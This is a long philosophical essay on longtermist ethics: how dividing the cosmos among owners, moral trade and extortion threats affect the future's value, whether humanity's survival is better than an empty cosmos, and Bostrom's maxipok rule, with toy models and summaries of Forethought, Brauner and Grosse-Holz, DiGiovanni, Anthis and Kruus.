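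Dividing power also changes the risk of cruelty. Suppose one in every hundred potential owners is cruel. If we picked one at random to rule everything, the chance of a wholly cruel cosmos would be 1 per cent. If we divided the cosmos equally among a hundred owners picked at random, the chance that at least one was cruel would be about 63 per cent, but cruel owners' expected share would still be 1 per cent. The two options are equally good on a linear view, but a person who thinks nothing can outweigh torture should prefer the single ruler.

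In reality, a dictator would not be a random person. Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people are overrepresented among those who seize power. If they are right, even someone who cares only about avoiding the worst suffering has a reason to prefer division.

### Would the owners come to agree?

The division would matter much less if all the owners eventually came to want the same good things. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue this is unlikely. Most people today value health, wealth and freedom, but partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people's deeper aims may diverge. For example, a life designed to maximize pleasure might become a uniform state of bliss with hardly any desires, which would seem a poor life to someone who thinks satisfying desires is what matters.

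MacAskill and Moorhouse think that moral reflection has barely started, so we can infer little from today's agreement about where further reflection will lead. Similarly, two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

The argument doesn't depend on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may seem so alien that people ignore them after learning them, or deliberately avoid learning them. If there aren't, people who reflect in different ways have little reason to reach exactly the same conclusions. Even two convinced utilitarians would need to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

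### The argument from abundance

Owners who never agree about morality might still do a lot of good if they were rich enough. A second house improves a person's life less than the first, and a hundredth hardly at all, but the thousandth person helped benefits as much as the first. So as people get richer, even those who care only slightly about others should eventually prefer spending an extra pound on doing good to spending it on themselves.

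Economists describe such a person with a quasilinear utility function, in which one part levels off and the other is a straight line. Let x be what a person spends on themselves and y what they spend on doing good, both measured in average incomes. A person who cares very little about others might have the utility function

U = ln(x) + y/1,000,000.

Suppose an extra unit of resources adds about 1/x to people's utility if they spend it on themselves, where x is the amount they already spend that way, and one millionth if they spend it on doing good. They will spend their first million units on themselves and everything after that on others, so someone with a billion units would give away 99.9 per cent. The owner of a galaxy would be far richer than that and would give away an even larger share.

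Forethought accepts that most resources will probably go to whatever people want without limit, but points out that what they want may not be to do good. Some unlimited wants are selfish. Someone might want to live twice as long, make twice as many blissful copies of themselves or collect galaxies. Others are competitive, such as wanting more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. One person who wants to be the richest is satisfied once they are, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. Other wants are ideological, such as building endless temples to a god. A sadist's wish for more victims could also be unlimited, and abundance would then increase the share of resources put to bad use.

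Today's billionaires provide some evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Billionaires give away roughly $50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of that income. The $50 billion is a rough estimate based on giving by everyone with more than $30 million, who together gave about $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth.

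A footnote to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a more encouraging figure. Billionaires reinvest most of their income, so giving may be 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. That fits the argument from abundance better, but they haven't yet decided how to use the money they reinvest, and some may value it mainly for the power it brings. The evidence suggests that great wealth leads to some generosity, but not that giving becomes the main use of that wealth.

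Altruists' share of wealth might grow in the long run, because they have a reason to save and invest for as long as it takes to help others, while people who want to enjoy their money have a reason to spend it now. But a patient egoist or zealot can save just as well, and if star systems are allocated within decades, savings will have little time to grow.

### Moral trade

People who disagree about what is good can still make deals that both sides think improve the world. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends, Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about global poverty but not animals. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each gives up a little and gets something they value much more. Ord calls this moral trade, because it is possible only when people's moral views differ.

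MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the cosmos. Suppose most people have fairly ordinary moral views and think a common-sense utopia would be nearly as good as any possible future. A small minority are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into their utopia while the minority fill every other galaxy with happy lives. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted.

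The gains from trade could be enormous. If the utilitarians started with 1 per cent of the cosmos and everyone else left their distant galaxies idle, the future would be worth about 0.01 by the utilitarians' standards. If the utilitarians acquired those galaxies through trade, it would be worth almost 1. The majority would hardly miss the distant galaxies and might trade them for something modest, such as help in building their utopia sooner. People might also trade because some want planets suitable for life, or because they differ in their attitudes to risks, such as finding that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

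Most of these deals would need to happen before large-scale settlement, when people could buy and sell claims to galaxies that nobody had reached. As Ord points out, each side would have to trust the other to keep its promises. Advanced AI might solve this by enforcing unbreakable contracts. But buyers at home could never check what happened in most of the reachable region, so the ships would have to carry the means of enforcement.

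Trade achieves much less when both sides want every galaxy. Suppose two groups each hold half of the cosmos, value resources linearly and see no value in what the other group does. Without a deal, each gets half the value it would get from the whole cosmos. A deal can make both better off only if some use of a galaxy gives each group more than half as much value as its own favourite use. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. For example, people who value only pleasure and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. But if each group's ideal is very specific, a hybrid may be a poor substitute for both. Groups with similar interests can be especially hard to reconcile. Two people who want to fill the cosmos with worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

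This is in tension with the argument from abundance, because if great wealth leads people to pursue their unlimited wants, fewer people will be willing to sell galaxies cheaply. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand has the right altruistic values, such people might make up one in a hundred of those with roughly linear wants of any kind. So on a linear view, even a very active market might leave most of the cosmos with people who lack the right values.

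A market also doesn't favour kind buyers over cruel ones. An owner who has no use for a distant galaxy and doesn't care what happens there would sell it to a sadist for the right price. Ord notes that a moral trade is sure to be an improvement only by the standards of those who make it, and may be worse by everyone else's.

### Paying people not to cause suffering

A minority who care about suffering could pay others to prevent it. In Forethought's example, most people might care little about digital minds, but the minority could pay for them to be treated well if this required few resources.

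Suppose indifferent owners fill 70 per cent of the cosmos with computers that suffer as they work, and painless software would need 1 per cent more energy. Switching all the computers would take 0.7 per cent of the cosmos's resources. A compassionate group with 29 per cent could easily supply this, and even a group with 1 per cent could do so by giving up most of its share. A group with 0.1 per cent could supply only a seventh of it. The owners would agree because they would get the same work done and lose nothing they care about.

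Someone who wants the suffering itself is much harder to bargain with. A sadist who also wanted other things might stop if offered enough of them. But if victims were the only thing the sadist wanted without limit, any galaxies offered in trade would be useful only for creating more victims. An owner who wanted authentic wilderness might also refuse to make it painless, whatever was offered in return.

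Payments can also encourage harm. Ord imagines someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. Buyers therefore need to know what the seller would have done without the deal, and no contract can guarantee that. Ord expects people to stop offering such payments if they come to believe the offers make things worse overall. That would remove the incentive to cause new harm, but it wouldn't help existing victims.

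None of this works unless the minority has something to bargain with. If a few people hold all the power, they may not include anyone who cares about suffering. Under majority rule, the majority might ban whatever the minority values most. Compassionate people could ask for a lot if they bargain before people become extremely rich, when many would be satisfied with a guarantee of comfort and safety in return. Once everyone has those things, they will bargain over their unlimited wants, which are much harder to satisfy.

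### Threats

The concern that leads compassionate people to trade resources for good treatment also makes them vulnerable to extortion. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, the world will probably be worse by his standards than if Alice had never been there. People who take no pleasure in suffering might therefore still cause it. Alice could instead threaten to withhold something good, but threatening harm usually gives her more leverage for the same sacrifice.

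People who make threats hope they won't have to carry them out, but they might do so if they had firmly committed to a threat and their target had firmly committed never to give in. Even if nobody ever carried out a threat, compassionate people could lose most of their resources to extortion, particularly if they refused to make threats of their own.

Forethought gives an example of how much damage a small share of resources can do. Everyone uses resources perfectly, except that carried-out threats turn 1 per cent of them to the worst suffering. If happiness and suffering weigh equally, the future's value falls from 1 to 0.98, because those resources no longer do 0.01 of good and instead do 0.01 of harm. If suffering weighs a hundred times as much as happiness, the future is worth 0.99 − (100 × 0.01) = −0.01, slightly worse than an empty cosmos.

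Courts already punish blackmail, but it is hard to write a rule that stops every harmful threat without banning ordinary hard bargaining. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would accept such a rule or keep to it. They haven't studied threats in depth, and little public research exists, partly because writing about threats can make them more likely.

Their verdicts on whether trade would lead to a future with most of the attainable value depend on the moral view and on threats. The middle column covers the case where carried-out threats use up a small but meaningful share of resources. Joint views subtract the bad from the good before applying any limit, while separate views limit the good and the bad individually.

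| Moral view | With some carried-out threats | If people can prevent them |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, joint, suffering doesn't weigh much more than happiness | Likely | Likely |
| Ceiling, joint, suffering weighs much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Ceiling and an equally low floor, separate | Unlikely, with a value of about zero at most | Likely |
| Ceiling but no floor, separate | Unlikely, and probably worse than an empty cosmos | Likely |
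| Linear, suffering doesn't weigh much more | Uncertain, but probably not | Unlikely |
| Linear, suffering weighs much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The last column is too optimistic if some owners are cruel even when they aren't carrying out threats. A galaxy of torture is equally bad whether its owner is carrying out a threat or enjoys it. Preventing threats therefore leads to a good outcome on the separate views only if nobody causes large-scale suffering for any other reason.

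### An example with three groups

Suppose a neutral group holds 70 per cent of the cosmos and leaves it idle, a good group uses 29 per cent for flourishing, and a cruel group uses 1 per cent for suffering. If the good and cruel groups both use their shares with maximum efficiency, the future is worth 0.29 − (0.01 × r) on the linear view, where r is the exchange rate. This future is better than an empty cosmos if r is below 29.

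The neutral group can satisfy all its wants with 10 per cent of the cosmos, so it trades the other 60 per cent it holds to the good group in return for help in settling its favourite galaxies sooner. This raises the good group's share to 89 per cent. The good group then offers the cruel group 4 per cent of the cosmos to stop causing suffering. The cruel group accepts because it also enjoys building monuments to itself, and it can now build them across 5 per cent of the cosmos.

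But the contract doesn't rule out new threats. The cruel group demands another 25 per cent of the cosmos and threatens to use everything it has for suffering if the good group refuses. If the good group gives in, its share falls to 60 per cent. If it refuses and the cruel group carries out the threat, the good share stays at 85 per cent but the bad share rises to 5 per cent, five times what it was at the start.

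| Stage | Good share | Bad share | Value at r = 1 | Value at r = 10 | Value at r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 29% | 1% | 0.28 | 0.19 | −0.71 |
| After buying the idle galaxies | 89% | 1% | 0.88 | 0.79 | −0.11 |
| After paying the cruel group to stop | 85% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| If the good group gives in to the threat | 60% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| If the cruel group carries out the threat | 85% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.35 | −4.15 |

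At an exchange rate of 1, giving the cruel group the 4 per cent to stop is a mistake even without the threat, because the happiness it could have produced outweighs the suffering it prevented. The deal is worthwhile at any rate above 4 if the cruel group keeps the agreement. If the group carries out the threat anyway, a person with an exchange rate of 100 will wish that nobody had made the deal.

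The prices are invented, and the result depends most on whether the neutral group is willing to sell. If it wanted to fill its galaxies with temples instead of leaving them idle, it might sell none of them. The good share would then stay close to 29 per cent, and anything traded to the cruel group would have to come out of that share.

On bounded views, the same deals have very different effects. If good and bad are added jointly and weigh equally, the future is worth almost 1 at every stage, even if the cruel group carries out its threat. If they are added separately, with a floor as far below zero as the ceiling is above it, the future starts out worth about 0. Buying the idle galaxies then adds almost nothing, while paying the cruel group to stop raises the value to almost 1.

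## Is humanity's survival better than an empty cosmos in expectation?

If humanity survives, the cosmos might be half good, ruled by a tyrant or divided among many owners, and nobody can choose exactly which. To compare survival with an empty cosmos, we have to multiply the value of each possible future by its probability and add up the results. The people who have tried to estimate that sum, the expected value of survival, disagree even about whether it is positive or negative.

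### The case for survival

Brauner and Grosse-Holz made an early and detailed attempt to answer this question in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They assume that what happens billions of years from now matters morally, and that we should aim for what we would want after ideal reflection rather than what we want today. For much of the argument, they also assume the total view, applied to all sentient beings.

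They begin by imagining today's world spreading through space unchanged. For every person alive there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders, many of which die painfully soon after birth. Total welfare depends on how much an insect's experience counts compared with a person's. In their model, the total is positive if beings count in proportion to their number of neurons, but negative if they count in proportion to the square root of that number. A person with a million times as many neurons as an insect would count a million times as much under the first weighting but only a thousand times as much under the second. Several other inputs were guesses, and changing them could also reverse the result.

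Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore turn to what future people would want for the world beyond their own lives. These preferences are "parallel" to ours if they match what we would want on reflection, "anti-parallel" if they are the exact opposite, and "orthogonal" if they concern things we consider neutral. A machine that wants only paperclips has orthogonal preferences, since we don't particularly dislike paperclips and it doesn't particularly dislike flourishing life.

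If future people think carefully about ethics, with more knowledge and time than we have, their values should end up closer to parallel with ours than to anti-parallel. If they don't, or if their values drift at random, those values will probably end up orthogonal to ours, because there are far more ways to want something irrelevant than to want the exact opposite. In either case, few of them are likely to want something we would consider terrible.

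People with orthogonal preferences could still do great harm by accident. They might create what Brauner and Grosse-Holz call sentient "tools", such as farm animals, digital workers or characters in simulations, which might far outnumber their owners. But people design tools to do a job, not to feel as much as possible, so a mind built to be happy could produce much more happiness than a badly treated tool produces suffering with the same resources. A few altruists who deliberately created such minds might therefore outweigh a lot of accidental misery.

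This argument can hold even if most futures aren't good, as long as the good ones contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue. They would because people would be trying to create that value, while hardly anyone would be trying to create the disvalue. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space has positive expected value on a majority of welfare-based views, though not an overwhelming one, and negative value only on views that give suffering a lot of extra weight.

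Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider the side effects of trying to prevent extinction. A programme against pandemics, for example, would prevent many disasters that humanity would survive. After hundreds of millions of deaths, the survivors might have worse values or race recklessly to build AI. They roughly estimate that preventing such disasters does half as much long-term good as preventing extinction. With these effects included, they call the value of reducing extinction risks other than AI "robustly positive". Even on the most sceptical view they could construct, they consider such work roughly neutral.

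### Could later generations correct a mistake?

Because extinction is permanent, someone who is unsure whether the future will be good might want to keep humanity alive and let wiser descendants decide. Bostrom argued in 2013 that preserving this choice has great "option value", and MacAskill wrote in 2014 that humanity could always let itself die out later.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option is worth little and illustrate this with invented figures for the value of settling space. Suppose all four combinations in the table are equally likely.

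| Who controls the future | If preventing suffering matters most | If creating happiness matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent rulers | −100 | −5 |
| Good rulers | −10, or 0 if they decide not to expand | 100 |

Without the option to stop, the expected value is −3.75. If good rulers stop whenever expansion is bad, it rises to −1.25. If indifferent rulers did the same, it would rise to 25. Almost all of the option's possible benefit is lost because the rulers who would do the most harm wouldn't use it.

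*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, part of a master's thesis in philosophy, bases the same conclusion on what our descendants would need in order to use the option. They would have to be able to change course and willing to do so for moral reasons. A civilisation powerful, coordinated and altruistic enough for that would probably have a good future already.

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, raises two further objections in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022). The first is that the argument is circular, because it assumes that humanity will use its power well, which is what pessimists doubt. The second is that expansion may be impossible to stop, because nobody at home can recall most self-copying probes once they have left for other galaxies. Anthis does accept that a surviving civilisation has more possible futures than an extinct one.

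Option value is therefore a good reason to delay settling space until people know more about what they would be spreading, but a much weaker reason to expect survival to turn out well.

### DiGiovanni's critique

In a 2021 reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Anthony DiGiovanni accepts that the distant future matters and that we should follow our reflective preferences, but rejects the assumption that enough happiness can make up for any suffering.

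His main argument uses what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, a world where everyone is extremely happy and nobody suffers could be worse than a world with a larger number of people in constant agony, provided that the second world also had enough people whose lives were barely worth living. People who accept Parfit's original Repugnant Conclusion may still reject this one, because nobody is in agony in Parfit's example. Giving suffering a fixed extra weight doesn't avoid the problem, because if suffering counts ten times as much, ten times as many barely good lives will be enough to outweigh the agony.

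DiGiovanni therefore takes seriously the view that nothing can outweigh sufficiently intense suffering. Defenders of this view have trouble explaining where the threshold lies, but his argument only requires that the view be reasonable enough to deserve some weight. He also suspects that we are biased in favour of existence. We probably wouldn't blame a supernatural being for declining to create humans if there had never been any.

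The rest of his critique is mostly about prediction. Our descendants may understand the world better than we do and still make it worse, because the values that spread furthest will tend to be those that favour spreading, whether or not they are kind. People who care about nature might also take wildlife to other planets. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals, or simulations of them, would create as much expected suffering as adding the wildlife of one more Earth.

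DiGiovanni also questions how much good the altruists could do, since flourishing may require many things at once and suffering doesn't. Thomas Hurka considers a world of intense but mindless pleasure better than nothing, but not very good, and a world of intense pain vastly worse than nothing. Someone who agrees with Hurka can't assume that a thousand people pursuing the good will do more good than one person pursuing the bad does harm.

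One of their disagreements comes down to a single number. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that the universe may already contain suffering that humanity could relieve. They guess that there is a 20 per cent chance that we would discover such suffering, and that altruists would then spend 25 per cent of their resources on relieving it. In expectation, that is 5 per cent of altruistic resources. They also guess that future people will spend 40 times as much on altruism as on its opposite. If relieving suffering takes as many resources as creating it, each unit of suffering that people create comes with

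0.05 × 40 = 2

units that they relieve. On these figures, even a person who cares only about suffering should want humanity to survive. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio of altruism to its opposite is at most 10 to 1, partly because many well-meaning efforts would create more life and more suffering with it. People would then relieve only half a unit for each unit they created. The balance tips at 20 to 1, and neither side has data that could show which side of that line the future will fall on. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves call their figures wild guesses, and the result an upper bound.

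DiGiovanni accepts that work against extinction may promote peace and prevent smaller disasters. But he points out that people who want those benefits could pursue them directly, and that work with a positive expected value may still not be the best use of anyone's time.

### Twenty-three considerations

Anthis thinks both sides have relied on too few arguments, and lists 23. Six favour optimism and six favour pessimism, and these twelve form natural pairs.

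| For optimism | For pessimism |
|---|---|
| Violence, poverty and disease have declined | Humans have a terrible record of harming one another and animals |
| People mostly want good things, and technology helps them get what they want | People also want power, status and revenge |
| Evolution can favour altruism | Evolution tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
| Beings that can suffer may have the power to protect themselves | Most beings that can suffer may be powerless |
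| Cooperation benefits those who take part | Suffering can be useful as a threat |
| People may discover moral truths and act on them | People can remain unhappy however rich they become |

The other eleven could point either way. They include what life would be like for digital minds, how a civilisation would change after nearly dying out, and where the line falls between lives that are better than nothing and lives that are worse. If an AI filled the cosmos with beings who feel faint pleasure and slight boredom, a small shift in that line would turn the whole future from good to bad.

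Anthis also gives reasons to doubt most of the entries. For example, past moral progress often served the interests of those in power, who gained workers when they extended rights to more people. That gives little reason to expect similar progress for beings whose rights would benefit nobody else. Greater wealth hasn't clearly made people happier either. According to the General Social Survey, happiness in the United States has changed little since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic.

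Anthis then gave each consideration a subjective score and added up the scores using various methods. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how much one person's conclusion depends on the method of adding up, not how likely the future is to be good or bad. The considerations also overlap, so the same evidence can easily be counted twice. Anthis recommends treating all such estimates with strong skepticism, and the list is more useful as a check on what an argument has left out than as a measurement.

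Anthis concludes that longtermists, who consider improving the distant future a main moral priority, should shift resources from preventing extinction to making future lives better. Anthis guessed that more than 90 per cent of the longtermists with whom the subject came up had never considered whether the future's expected value was positive. Some of the shift Anthis recommended may have happened since. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) describes a move towards AI risks other than extinction. But she suggests causes such as fast AI progress and worries about American government, and suspects that social influences also played a part, so the change is poor evidence that the pessimists are right.

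### The argument from intention

Optimists rely most on the argument in the second row of Anthis's table. MacAskill develops it in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by comparing the best possible future, "eutopia", with the worst, "anti-eutopia". He thinks anti-eutopia would be more bad than eutopia would be good, but much less likely. *Is the future good in expectation?*, by trish, summarises the reason he gave in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours: some altruists will systematically pursue what is good, but very few sadists will systematically pursue what is bad.

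People might create something good simply because they want it, but it takes a more complicated story to explain why they would devote most of the cosmos to misery. Critics object that comparing these two extremes leaves out everything in between, where people pursue other goals and cause suffering as a by-product.

Factory farming is the main evidence that by-products matter. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 93 per cent of farmed animals live on factory farms, and their lives are probably worse than nothing on average. Farmers adopted these methods to produce meat, not to hurt animals. Most people surveyed say they care about farm animals' welfare, although answers to indirect questions suggest they care less than they claim. Yet meat consumption per person has risen for more than fifty years. Hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer, and many people mildly dislike it, but they still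 buy the meat.

Anthis notes that this evidence can support either side. If the suffering is unintended, it fits the claim that people want good things more than bad ones, but it also suggests that people's wishes affect outcomes less than optimists assume. One could also call the suffering intentional, since people know how to end it and choose not to. DiGiovanni imagines someone in 1921 predicting that moral progress would prevent any great increase in the suffering humans cause. Factory farming would have proved that person badly wrong. DiGiovanni expects people to find it even harder to sympathise with digital minds than with animals.

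Optimists reply that few people would choose factory farming if they could have the same meat without the suffering. One writer who makes this argument sees about a 70 per cent chance that future values will be at least slightly wrong and a 50 per cent chance that people will spread nature to a few other planets. The writer also sees a worryingly high chance, though below 50 per cent, that people will neglect the interests of digital minds, who would probably outnumber all other beings. The writer still expects the future to be good overall, because such errors would mostly waste resources rather than put them to the worst use, but thinks it would probably be bad if people neglected digital minds. These percentages are personal judgements with no calculation behind them.

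A simple model shows how much the argument depends on by-products. Suppose altruists use 4 per cent of the cosmos to create happiness and sadists use 0.1 per cent to create suffering. Indifferent owners hold the other 95.9 per cent, and their activities cause some suffering by accident. The table gives the break-even exchange rate for this future.

| Accidental suffering per unit of resources, compared with deliberate suffering | Break-even exchange rate |
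|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| A thousandth as much | about 20 |
| A hundredth as much | about 4 |
| A tenth as much | about 0.4 |

If accidents are a thousandth as efficient as sadists at causing suffering, they do about as much harm in total as the sadists. If they are a tenth as efficient, the future is bad even if happiness counts twice as much as suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz would object that the indifferent owners' tools might be happy. Evolution wouldn't shape digital minds that people designed, so we don't know how such minds would feel by default.

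Factory farming is strong evidence that enormous suffering can exist even if almost nobody wants it. It is weaker evidence about whether deliberate efforts to do good would outweigh that suffering, because no society has ever used a noticeable share of its resources to create as much happiness as possible. This lack of precedent is also a problem for the optimists, whose argument depends on people making such efforts.

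The argument also assumes that future minds will want roughly what people want now. A critic of MacAskill imagines people altering their brains to feel less anxiety and becoming more impulsive as a side effect. They would then choose the next alteration, and might go further than their ancestors would have dared. After thousands of rounds, their descendants might no longer share the motives that make most people today prefer kindness to cruelty.

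### What if we can't predict the future's value?

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint by Nicholas Kruus, examines what follows if we know little or nothing about whether the distant future will be good. Political and economic experts barely beat chance when forecasting more than about five years ahead, and even population projections rarely extend beyond about a century. Yet arguments for preventing extinction often assume that lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years.

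Kruus argues that if we know nothing at all, we should consider every possible utopia exactly as likely as the corresponding dystopia. The expected value of the distant future is then zero, and the main reason to prevent extinction is to save people alive today.

The preprint works out what this means for an earlier estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological disasters by 1 per cent of its current level. The cost of saving a year of life is

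C ÷ (N × L × R),

where C is the total cost, N is the number of such disasters expected this century, L is the number of years of life that each would destroy, and R is the proportional reduction in risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set L at 10^16 by including future generations. With only the eight billion people now alive, and 50 years of life for each, L falls to 4 × 10^11 and the cost of saving a year rises 25,000-fold. On five of the six estimates of the risk, it is then more than the roughly $100 that the best global health charities need to save a year of life.

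Even slight evidence that the future will be good reverses this. If the chance of a good future is 50.1 per cent rather than 50 per cent, preventing extinction is cheaper than the charities on four of the six estimates. In the preprint's model, the extra tenth of a percentage point is worth about 10^13 years of good life, or 25 times the remaining years of everyone now alive. If the future population is much smaller than the model assumes, the chance of a good future has to be higher for this to hold.

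*Axiological Cluelessness* concludes that if we have even slight knowledge of the future, and its population is large enough, the case for preventing extinction is robust. But by the same arithmetic, if the chance of a good future is 49.9 per cent, saving humanity leads to an expected loss of about 10^13 years of good life, which far outweighs the benefit to people alive today. The result also assumes that good and bad lives count equally. If a bad future counted twice as much as a good one of the same size, the good one would need a probability of about two-thirds to break even. The calculation therefore doesn't justify ignoring the uncertainty, because nearly everything depends on whether the probability of a good future is above or below the break-even point. The arguments from intention and from factory farming support opposite answers to that question.

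Five writers who had agreed to argue against Brauner and Grosse-Holz later gave their own estimates of the chance that reducing extinction risk does good. Three answered 50, 55 and 85 per cent. Another answered 95 per cent for risks from AI and 75 per cent for other risks. The fifth answered 30 per cent for pressing a button that reduced the risk and changed nothing else, but 75 per cent for real efforts to reduce it, mainly because work on AI safety also makes some of the worst futures less likely.

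### Why most doubters don't seek extinction

If survival is worse than an empty cosmos in expectation, it may seem to follow that people should try to end humanity. Views that put a ceiling on good but no floor under bad lead in that direction, as do views on which nothing can outweigh extreme suffering. So can strong aversion to risk. Suppose survival has a 70 per cent chance of leading to a future worth 1 and a 30 per cent chance of leading to one worth −1. The expected value is 0.4. One way to model risk aversion is to start from the worst outcome and multiply the possible improvement by the square of its probability. Survival is then worth

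−1 + (0.7² × 2) = −0.02,

which is slightly worse than an empty cosmos.

These are rankings of outcomes, and most people think morality also limits what we may do to bring about a better outcome. Killing eight billion people who want to live would be an extreme violation of their rights, whatever happened afterwards. Choosing to work on something other than preventing extinction violates nobody's rights in this way. DiGiovanni defends only that choice and argues against any attempt to make extinction more likely.

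He also argues that such attempts would backfire. Most disasters that could kill everyone are much more likely to leave survivors, and a world recovering from mass death could be more violent, less cooperative and more careless with dangerous technology. That would make the worst futures more likely. Even a successful attempt might not leave the cosmos empty, since wild animals would remain and another civilisation might later take humanity's place. The philosopher David Pearce, who thinks reducing suffering matters most, adds that only humans or their successors could end suffering in nature.

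People who doubt that humanity's survival is better than an empty cosmos have another reason to cooperate with those who want it. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, and people with unusual moral views depend on others' willingness to compromise. A movement associated with violence would lose that goodwill and discredit concern for suffering in general. It would also give up an unusually promising chance to compromise, because people who want a large and happy future don't want it to contain torture, and many would help prevent that.

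Uncertainty also counts against doing something so drastic and permanent. The sign of the expected value can depend on how we count an insect's neurons, or on whether we guess that altruism will outweigh its opposite by 10 to 1 or 40 to 1. If the distant future's expected value is zero, the harm to people alive today is decisive. Anyone who feels sure that it is negative should remember that most people who have thought carefully about the question disagree.

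People who doubt the value of survival can still try to make the future better if humanity does survive, for example by reducing the risk of cruel rule or by getting people to take the suffering of animals and digital minds seriously. This is one reply to a commenter who found it strange that doing nothing about extinction could be best when the stakes are so high either way. Brian Tomasik, who has written about reducing suffering since the 2000s, no longer supports work on extinction risks other than those from AI. He doesn't recommend the opposite either, and advises people who share his values to choose projects that more clearly reduce suffering.

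## Is it more important to prevent emptiness or to raise the good share?

Someone who expects humanity's survival to be good can either make survival more likely or make the future better if humanity survives, for example by helping to keep cruel or indifferent actors from controlling most of the cosmos. Bostrom's maxipok rule favours making catastrophe less likely over improving the futures that avoid it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people who follow the rule may sometimes make the future worse.

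### The rule and the assumption behind it

Under Maxipok, people trying to do good without favouring their own family, country or century should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. A permanent tyranny could be such a catastrophe, and so could an AI takeover, even if the AI kept some people alive. But the rule treats all outcomes that avoid catastrophe alike, so it gives no reason to prefer a cosmos with a good share of 90 per cent to one with 70 per cent.

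This would make sense if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal. Nobody could then do much to improve a future that avoided catastrophe, so people could only influence the chance of avoiding it. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall into two sharply separate groups, and less useful when they range continuously from bad to good. Forethought calls the two-group assumption "Dichotomy". Its exact version is that the difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or very large, and that nothing anyone does can produce a result in between.

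### Do decent civilisations drift towards the best?

Bostrom expected two groups because many civilisations that start out good enough might approach the best possible course over time. Forethought interprets this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would eventually achieve about 90 per cent. Similarly, objects near a planet don't stay suspended partway, because those that come close enough fall into orbit or hit the surface and the rest escape.

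The idea is more plausible than it may sound, because a decent civilisation would have billions of years to learn, argue and correct its mistakes. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable volume, so ten thousand years of debate before settlement would lose only one part in 500,000. If people eventually worked out what was best and acted on it, their early errors would hardly matter.

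Other defences of the assumption don't rely on drift. If value had a low ceiling, almost any decent future would be close to it. If the best use of resources were thousands of times better than the rest, nearly every future that missed it would count as nearly worthless. One could also defend the weaker assumption that most kinds of lock-in that move us away from the best future destroy more than nine-tenths of its value. Preventing them would then count as preventing existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already cover it.

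Forethought replies to the argument from drift by imagining an immortal dictator. Cultural evolution might push competing societies in one direction, but a dictator with no competitors could ignore the pressure. To drift towards the best outcome, the dictator would have to discover what was good and want to bring it about. A society without a dictator could fail in the same ways, or decisions made centuries earlier could prevent it from acting on what it had learned. Dividing the cosmos among groups with different values could also produce almost any result between worthless and ideal.

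Uncertainty weakens the assumption further. Suppose you give a 50 per cent chance to futures falling into two groups and a 50 per cent chance to their being spread evenly between worthless and ideal. You then give substantial probability to futures in the middle, and improving those futures is worth something. One could reply that the two-group view might deserve more influence than its probability suggests, if much more would be at stake were it true. For example, someone might think that civilisations drift towards the best only if there are objective moral truths, and that what happens to the cosmos matters far more if there are. Forethought answers that objective moral truths wouldn't guarantee any drift, because people could ignore them.

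### Splitting an action's effect in two

To compare the two kinds of work, Forethought measures each action against a baseline in which someone wastes the time or money instead. The gain in expected value from an action x is

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

Here P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action x, and P_b is that probability in the baseline. K_x is the expected value of the future if someone takes action x and catastrophe is avoided, and K_b is the same for the baseline. The first term, the "existential impact", is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, the "trajectory impact", is the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. Maxipok works well when the actions with the highest totals also have nearly the highest existential impact.

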